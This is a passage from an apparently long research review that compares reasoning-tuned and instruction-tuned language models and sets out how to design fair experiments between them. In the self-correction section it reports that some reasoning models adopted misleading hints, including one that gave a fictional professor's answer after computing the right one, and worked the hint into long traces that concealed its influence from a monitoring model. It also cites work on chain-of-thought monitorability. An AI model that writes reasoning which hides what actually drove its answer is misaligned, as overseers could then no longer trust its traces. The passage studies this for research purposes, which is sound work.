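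Across five Qwen models, the firewall raised the share of new answers from 35.3% to 53.6% and cut old answers from 39.2% to 3.7%. With the firewall, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking almost never repeated the old answer but gave the new one only 35.8% of the time, possibly because responses were limited to 256 tokens. But the firewall also made some answers worse. In 17.6% of the cases where a model had updated correctly without it, the model no longer gave the new answer when it was used.

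### One false sentence in the trace

A model can also mislead itself by misreading a detail and writing it down. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, imitated this by planting a false statement, such as the wrong colour for a bathroom wall, at the start of a model's thinking while leaving the image unchanged. They tested ten reasoning models on 3,000 questions and, for each model, counted only the questions it answered correctly both without a planted statement and with a true one.

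They also replaced each image with text containing the same fact, using a description of the scene for photographs and the underlying table for charts. The results table shows how often the models still reached the right answer after the false statement, on questions they could solve in both image and text form.

| Material | Evidence in an image | Evidence in text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 50% | 86% |
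| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 78% | 87% |

A neutral sentence in the same position left accuracy at about 94% to 96%, so the false content caused the drop in accuracy. The models could often overrule their own trace when the evidence was text, but did so much less often when it was a photograph. Even on easy natural-scene questions, which a model answered with more than 99% confidence on its own, it recovered from the false statement only 47.5% of the time on average.

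Charts and mathematics may be easier because a false number often produces an odd result or contradicts other printed information, while a wrong wall colour is as plausible as the right one. The models also differed widely. On natural scenes, Gemma-4-26B recovered 84% of the time, while ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered 16% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B was the only model that did worse with text than with images on these questions.

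The study had no instruction-tuned comparison, so it doesn't show that reasoning training causes this weakness. Part of the test also has no direct equivalent for a model that doesn't write a separate trace. Putting the false statement in the user's message would allow a comparison, but Lyu and colleagues ran that version only on reasoning models. In that version, Kimi-VL's recovery on natural scenes rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%, so a model that checks its own claims well may still defer to the user.

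Lack of attention to the image doesn't explain these failures. Traces that adopted the false statement kept at least 74% as much attention on the image as traces that recovered. Doubling the weight on the image changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points in the two models tested, far less than the 18-point gain in VisualSwap. The results may differ because the experiments used different models, or because VisualSwap's models had a whole trace to overcome and attention matters more after long reasoning.

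In a sample of 3,000 traces, those that ended with the false answer almost never mentioned a conflict with the image. More than half of the traces that recovered the correct answer didn't mention one either and just used the correct fact.

Prompting the models to check the statement against the image improved recovery on natural scenes by 2 to 15 points for all ten models. It also made some models less accurate when the statement was true. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy after a true statement fell from 100% to 79.6%.

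Training worked better. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces that checked a false statement against the image and corrected it. Recovery rose from 61.1% to 88.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% for MiMo-VL-7B. Fine-tuning on the same questions with true statements raised InternVL's recovery to only 69.6% and lowered MiMo-VL's to 58.8%. Practice at resolving conflicts therefore mattered more than additional reasoning examples.

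### Self-correction and hints

Reasoning training does seem to improve some kinds of self-correction. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, studied 18 models or modes, 12 instruction-tuned and 6 reasoning-trained. They compared each model's answer before reasoning with its answer afterwards:

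net gain = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers overturned

Both kinds of model often reached an answer early and then kept justifying it, but the reasoning-trained models generally had larger net gains. The published counts for Qwen3-VL-8B show where its advantage came from on mathematics problems with diagrams, which were presented either with a full written description or entirely as an image.

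| Version and format | Right before reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 62% | 59% | 11% | 78% |
| Thinking, full text | 29% | 60% | 4% | 70% |
| Instruct, image only | 35% | 52% | 31% | 58% |
| Thinking, image only | 25% | 49% | 15% | 58% |

The Thinking version corrected about the same share of its wrong answers as the Instruct version but changed fewer right ones. Its initial accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, because it had to answer before doing the reasoning it had been trained to do. Despite its higher net gain, its final accuracy was no higher than the Instruct version's.

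The results for InternVL3.5 are more favourable to reasoning. On the full-text problems, turning on its thinking mode raised final accuracy from 61.7% to 68.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.5% to 80.3% for the 38-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then added misleading hints to the image-only problems. The image contained everything needed to solve the problem, but the text suggested a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. Most hints made both kinds of model more likely to give the suggested answer. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking calculated the right length and confirmed it, then gave the professor's answer.

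Another model read the traces and tried to detect the hints' influence. When told that a hint might be present, it did better on the reasoning-trained models, which mentioned hints more openly, as they do in text-only tests. But when asked only whether an answer relied mainly on the image or the text, it did better on the instruction-tuned models.

The instruction-tuned models' shorter traces made contradictions easier to spot. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, found that this wasn't an option, and chose the hinted 90° without mentioning the hint. The reasoning-trained models could instead work the hinted answer into a long argument that appeared to come from the diagram. A reader who didn't know about the hint could therefore mistake reliance on text for careful reading of the image.

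This comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which belong to different model generations, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Qwen3-VL-Instruct, which was included in the first part of the study, would have been a much closer match for the Thinking model.

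## How to compare the two kinds of model fairly

Reasoning-tuned and instruction-tuned models often differ in size, age and developer as well as in training. Comparing matched pairs removes some of these differences. Researchers can match models in four ways, each suited to a slightly different question.

### Four kinds of matched pair

| Pair | What both sides share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
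| One model with thinking on and off | All of the weights | The examples that taught each mode; reasoning may continue when thinking is off |
| Thinking and Instruct releases from one developer | Family, size and usually the base model | Everything in the later training |
| A distilled model and an instruction-tuned model of the same size | Size, and sometimes the base model | The teacher, the training data and the training method |
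| Two models that the experimenter trains | Base model, questions and amount of training | Whatever the experimenter chooses to vary |

Switching thinking on and off is the most useful comparison for someone who already has a model and wants to know which setting to use. It can't show the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both modes.

Comparing Thinking and Instruct releases comes closer to testing the effect of training, but each release is the product of a full training recipe. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared how often thinking and instruct models show behaviours such as self-correction. They list five pairs of the same family and size, including Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3 7B, and caution that the models in a pair may differ by more than one training stage.

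After supervised fine-tuning alone, the Think version of Olmo corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses and the Instruct version in 1.0%. But Instruct was trained from a Think checkpoint, so the 1.0% comes from a model that had already learned to reason at length.

A fair comparison also requires checking which model a distilled model was built on. DeepSeek built its 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen models on the general Qwen2.5 base models, but built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter ones on Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model therefore differs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even before reasoning training, and Nyandwi and colleagues class it as unmatched. The climate-claims experiment avoided this problem because it compared the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. DeepSeek built its 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model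 on an instruction-tuned release, so that model had both instruction tuning and reasoning training.

### Why the off switch is an imperfect control

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, used GPT-OSS-20B to check for reasoning in the answers of three small Qwen3 models with thinking off. It detected reasoning in 92% to 100% of responses to mathematics and science questions. These rates don't by themselves show that the off setting failed, because the one prompt they print includes an instruction to reason step by step, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model would also write some reasoning in reply.

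Their better evidence comes from three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One was trained only on reasoning examples, one only on direct solutions, and a hybrid was trained on both and learned to switch between them. The table shows the three versions' results on a standard set of mathematics problems.

| Training examples | Accuracy, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Average tokens, thinking off |
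|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 86.7% | – | – |
| Direct solutions only | – | 53.1% | 430 |
| Both | 86.1% | 77.4% | 2,971 |

With thinking off, the hybrid wrote about seven times as much as the model trained only on direct solutions, and it was 24 points more accurate. Turning thinking on raised the hybrid's accuracy by 8.7 points, but the two single-purpose models differ by 33.6 points. Testing only the hybrid would therefore understate the difference by about three quarters.

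The amount of leakage varies with the problems and the training recipe. On harder competition problems, the hybrid averaged only 854 tokens with thinking off and scored 5%, little better than the 2.3% of the model trained on direct solutions. Wang and colleagues cut the average length of a hybrid's direct answers from 1,085 to 585 tokens, without losing accuracy, by using more direct examples and teaching reasoning first. Turning thinking off can therefore have different effects in different developers' models.

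How often models reason visibly with thinking off also depends on the form of the question. *Thinking Inertia* reports that they did so least on yes-or-no questions, more on multiple-choice questions and most on open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended answers. Across five models, prompts that demanded only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. A researcher who forces direct answers may therefore be measuring the loss of accuracy caused by the restriction.

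A model that gives only an answer may still have reasoned without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a written trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

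Comparing an older Instruct model with a newer Thinking one can be unfair, because the newer base model may be better at reasoning in any mode. Better base models also complicate comparisons across generations. If the gap between results with thinking on and off shrinks, direct answers may have improved while thinking remained just as useful.

### How size and family change the result

Nyandwi and colleagues tested Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL at four sizes on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images.

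| Parameters | Thinking | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 72.0% | 53.7% | +18.3 points |
| 4 billion | 71.7% | 74.0% | −2.3 points |
| 8 billion | 77.0% | 71.0% | +6.0 points |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 81.7% | +1.7 points |

Testing only the smallest pair would have shown a large benefit from reasoning training, while testing only the next size up would have shown none. There were only 300 questions, and if the two scores are treated as independent, only the gap at 2 billion parameters is clearly larger than chance would produce. At 32 billion, the Instruct version's stated confidence matched the strength of its reasoning more often (78.0% of responses against 71.7%).

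The choice of task can also reverse the result. Across all the models tested, thinking versions were more accurate on four of six benchmarks and level on a fifth. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, instruct models scored 58.4% and thinking models 54.1%, apparently because the instruct models' shortcuts often worked.

The effect of reasoning training also differs between model families. In *Medmarks* (2026), Warner, Grandhi and colleagues ran 61 models on medical benchmarks and found that reasoning versions usually beat their instruction-tuned counterparts. The exception was the Ministral family, whose reasoning versions did worse on almost every dataset. Anyone who tested only that family would have concluded that reasoning training does harm. The researchers could not tell whether the Ministral reasoning models had forgotten medical knowledge, had too little training or had learned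 from unsuitable data.

In another comparison, Baichuan-M2, a medical model, outperformed the general Qwen model it was built on. As Warner and colleagues point out, Baichuan-M2 is also a reasoning model and the Qwen model is not, so the gain could come from either the medical training or the reasoning training.

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes: its total number of parameters and the smaller number it uses for each token. The total affects how much the model can store, and the active number affects how much it computes per token. GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token and GPT-OSS-20B uses about 4 billion, so the two do similar amounts of computation per token although the larger has six times as many parameters in total.

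Two models can have similar total parameter counts but very different active parameter counts, or the reverse. In ConflictQA, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had almost four times as many total parameters as Qwen3-8B but less than half as many active ones, so the two are not a fair match on either count. Only a pair with the same architecture is equal on both.

### Training both models from one base

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics questions. Two versions learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen3 model, which wrote one set with thinking off and the other with thinking on. The third learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The researchers then tested all three on mathematics and on unrelated tasks.

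| Training | Mathematics | Following instructions | Commonsense | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7% | 69.2% | 67.7% | 10.0% |
| Imitation, teacher's thinking off | 32.3% | 41.4% | 66.1% | 5.3% |
| Imitation, teacher's thinking on | 49.8% | 42.3% | 38.2% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 28.2% |

The two imitation runs differ in whether the examples contained long reasoning traces, so comparing them isolates the effect of the traces. Instruction-following fell by about 27 points in both runs, so the traces did not cause that loss. Commonsense accuracy fell by almost 30 points with the traces and by less than 2 without them, so the traces probably caused that drop.

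Comparing a model trained to imitate reasoning with one trained by reinforcement learning varies the training method instead. Both methods taught the model to reason and greatly improved its mathematics, but the version trained by reinforcement learning did much better on the other three tasks. "Reasoning-tuned" therefore covers two kinds of training that can have opposite side effects, and results from distilled models may not apply to models trained like R1.

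On the passages, the base model got only 10% right, even though the task mostly requires finding an answer in a short text. Many of its failures may therefore be answers in the wrong form. If so, part of the apparent change in ability is a change in how often the model answered in a form the grader could accept.

The study also has no model trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly, so it can't show whether the gains from reinforcement learning depended on the reasoning. A full design would train four models from the same base, one for each combination of training method and response style (reasoning first or answering directly).

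Among the experiments on evidence, the study of edited scientific papers came closest to this approach. It trained the same base model either on answers alone or on both reasoning and answers.

### Settings that can look like effects of training

A well-matched pair can still produce a misleading result if the two models run under different conditions.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the training. Nyandwi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 500 mathematics problems with two different prompts. One encouraged it to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right domain knowledge and notice missing information, and the other instructed it to express doubt at every step. The model scored 90.6% with the first prompt, 80.2% with the second and 84.8% with neither. A gap of several points between two models could therefore come from a slight difference in their prompts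 alone.

Researchers should give both models the same prompt wording but use each model's own chat template, the fixed text and markers that separate the user's message from the model's turn. The template often controls whether thinking is on. To turn thinking off, researchers should use the official setting instead of inserting an empty thought, because an empty thought can lower accuracy.

Token limits are harder to equalise. A reasoning model that reaches its limit before it finishes may give no answer, and one model in *Medmarks* reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens in 13% of its responses. A low limit can also lead a model to decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash often did so after running out of a budget of 256 thinking tokens, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*.

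The simplest solution is to set the output limit so high that neither model reaches it, and to count any unfinished responses. This compares the models as people would normally use them, though the reasoning model will cost more to run. To compare them at equal cost, evaluators could sample several answers from the instruction-tuned model and take a majority vote.

Developers also recommend different sampling settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. In Nyandwi and colleagues' study, Kimi-VL's Thinking version sampled its words at random, while its Instruct version always chose the most likely word. Following each developer's advice is reasonable, but a second run with common settings would show whether the difference in settings affects the results. The two models should also run at the same numerical precision, since Warner and colleagues found small but consistent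 losses when they compressed a model's weights to 4 bits.

Both kinds of model also have to answer under the same setup, because a model may follow an outdated reasoning trace when it continues from that trace but follow the evidence when it answers in a separate call.

Finally, a strict grader can penalise one kind of model for its style. Warner and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose the right option but lost the point for formatting it badly, so they wrote a grader that accepts the option's letter, its text or both. They also shuffled the order of the options. On one small dataset, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points across shuffled runs, compared with 2 points when the order stayed the same.

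### Declining to answer

A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by answering less often. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* compared several models with and without thinking on factual questions, and prompted most of the models to answer only when sure. The table gives three of the results. Its last column is the share of attempted questions that the model answered wrong.

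| Model and questions | Right: off / on | Wrong: off / on | Declined: off / on | Wrong when it answered: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single facts | 12.6% / 22.4% | 29.1% / 48.1% | 58.3% / 29.5% | 70% / 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, single facts | 3.8% / 3.3% | 77.1% / 30.0% | 19.1% / 66.7% | 95% / 90% |
| GPT-5, several facts | 14.6% / 64.9% | 10.4% / 15.4% | 75.0% / 19.7% | 42% / 19% |

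(For GPT-5, "off" is its minimal reasoning setting.)

Thinking changed how many questions Gemini and Qwen answered much more than it changed the share of their answers that were wrong. Gemini therefore gave many more wrong answers with thinking on and Qwen gave many fewer, so counting wrong answers alone exaggerates the change in their reliability. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers with thinking on, but it attempted over three times as many questions and got a much smaller share of them wrong.

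The error rate among answered questions is also an imperfect measure, because the two modes answered different questions. A second run that requires an answer to every question removes this difference. The instruction to decline also affects models unequally. It made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline more than 80% of questions, so the researchers gave those two models different prompts, which makes their results hard to compare with the rest.

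Those questions came without documents, but the same problem arises when evidence conflicts. A model that always declined to answer would never repeat a falsehood. Researchers should therefore report how often each model gave the right answer, the misleading one, or both, and how often it declined to answer or failed to finish.

### Measuring the difference

To find out whether a conflict affects one model more than the other, a researcher can compare how much each one's accuracy changes:

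effect = (reasoning model's accuracy with conflict − without) − (instruction-tuned model's accuracy with conflict − without)

A positive result means the reasoning model lost less. For Qwen3-8B with two misleading snippets, the effect of thinking is −19.2 − (−11.5) = −7.7 points, although the model was still more accurate with thinking on.

Thinking can raise a model's accuracy even without a conflict, and this higher starting point can cause part of such a result. One remedy is to keep only the questions that both models answer correctly without a conflict, so that both start at 100%. The researcher should ask each question several times during selection, because a single right answer may be a lucky guess. The remaining questions will be easier than average, so results on the full set are worth reporting too.

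Both models should answer the same questions, and the analysis should compare them question by question. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better. If the reasoning model alone is right on 78 questions and the instruction-tuned model alone is right on 47, the test calculates how often chance would split those 125 questions at least that unevenly.

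The same idea gives the number of questions needed. Score each question +1 if only the reasoning model is right, −1 if only the instruction-tuned model is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy, *d*. If the models disagree on a share *D* of the questions, the variance of the scores is *D* − *d*². For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, *d* must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), which gives:

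number of questions = 2.8² × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions and the true difference in accuracy is 5 percentage points. The comparison then needs 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 questions. If each model answered a different set of questions, with accuracies of 70% and 75%, each set would need about 1,250 questions.

Many of the experiments on evidence are smaller than this. At the same rate of disagreement, a test with the 100 questions given to R1 and V3 could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. With ConflictQA's 430 two-source questions, the minimum is about 6 points.

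Testing whether the reasoning model's advantage differs by 5 points between two mirrored conditions takes more questions, because the researcher has to subtract one uncertain difference from another. If the results in the two conditions are unrelated, this roughly doubles the variance, so the test needs about 1,250 questions.

Asking the same question several times reduces the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add new questions, just as asking several questions about one document doesn't add new documents. A paired bootstrap can account for this. It draws a new sample of the original questions (or documents) thousands of times, keeps both models' results on each question together, and records how much the difference between them varies. Nyandwi and colleagues used this method for their prompting experiment, where the 5.8-point gain on 500 mathematics problems had a 95% interval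 from 2.6 to 9.0 points.

### Why more questions can't replace more families

All of these calculations show how certain a result is for the two models compared, but a claim about reasoning training in general has to hold for other pairs too.

The image-swap experiment tested each model on 800 image pairs, enough for a fairly precise result. After the swap, the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL scored an average of 21 points below their Instruct counterparts. ERNIE's Thinking version scored 9 points below its counterpart, and Kimi's scored 6 points above. The four Qwen sizes count as one family because they share a developer and a training recipe. The average difference across the three families is −8 points, but with so few families and so much variation, the 95% interval runs from about −42 to +26. The results are strong evidence about Qwen3-VL but only weak evidence about reasoning training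 in general.

When several families each answer their own set of questions, the uncertainty in the average is:

standard error = √[(variance between families + variance of scores / questions per family) / number of families]

If the true effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 5 points, testing three families on 620 questions each gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the average effect. Using ten times as many questions per family would reduce it only to 2.9, while doubling the number of families would reduce it to 2.2.

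### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reasoning training helps a model choose between a written report and a table.

The researcher invents 1,250 facts about fictional companies, such as how many people each employs, so that no model can answer from memory. Every prompt contains a report and a table, both dated, and asks for the latest figure. The dates give the model a good reason to trust one source over the other, which ConflictQA did not provide. Each question has three versions. The sources agree in the first, the report is out of date in the second, and the table is out of date in the third. The report comes first in half the prompts.

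The researcher pairs a Thinking release with an Instruct release of the same total and active size from each of six model families, such as Qwen, Olmo, Ministral, Kimi, InternVL and ERNIE. They then test each Instruct model twice, once letting it answer directly and once asking it to reason first. The difference between those two runs measures the benefit of writing out reasoning, and the difference between the Instruct model's reasoned run and the Thinking model's run measures what the different training adds.

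In the main test, the researcher sends each prompt to each model three times, each time as a new request, for a total of 202,500 responses. The wording is the same for every model, and each request uses the model's official chat template, the developer's recommended sampling settings and a very high token limit. A smaller second run uses the same sampling settings for every model. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the current figure alone. The researcher separately records outdated figures, answers that give both current and outdated figures, refusals and unfinished responses.

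Here are some invented results for one family:

| Model | Sources agree | Report out of date | Table out of date | Average of the two conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, reasoning first | 94% | 74% | 62% | 68% |
| Thinking | 96% | 78% | 70% | 74% |

The conflict lowers the Instruct model's score by 26 points and the Thinking model's by 22, so the effect is +4 points. Both models do better when the table is the current source, the Instruct model by 12 points and the Thinking model by 8, so the Thinking model also favours tables less. It improves on the Instruct model in both mirrored conditions, as expected if its training improved its judgement.

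Suppose the effects in the six families are +4, +7, +1, −3, +6 and +3 points. The average is +3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +6.8, so the researcher can't rule out that reasoning training makes no difference on average. Six more families with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to about +0.7 to +5.3.

Even that result would reflect every difference in how the developers trained the two releases. To isolate the cause, the researcher would also train four models from one open base model on the same questions. Two would learn by imitation and two by reinforcement learning, and in each pair one would write out its reasoning while the other answered directly. The reasoning would be the likely cause if only the two models that reasoned became better at choosing the current source, and the training method would be the likely cause if only the two reinforcement-trained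 models did.
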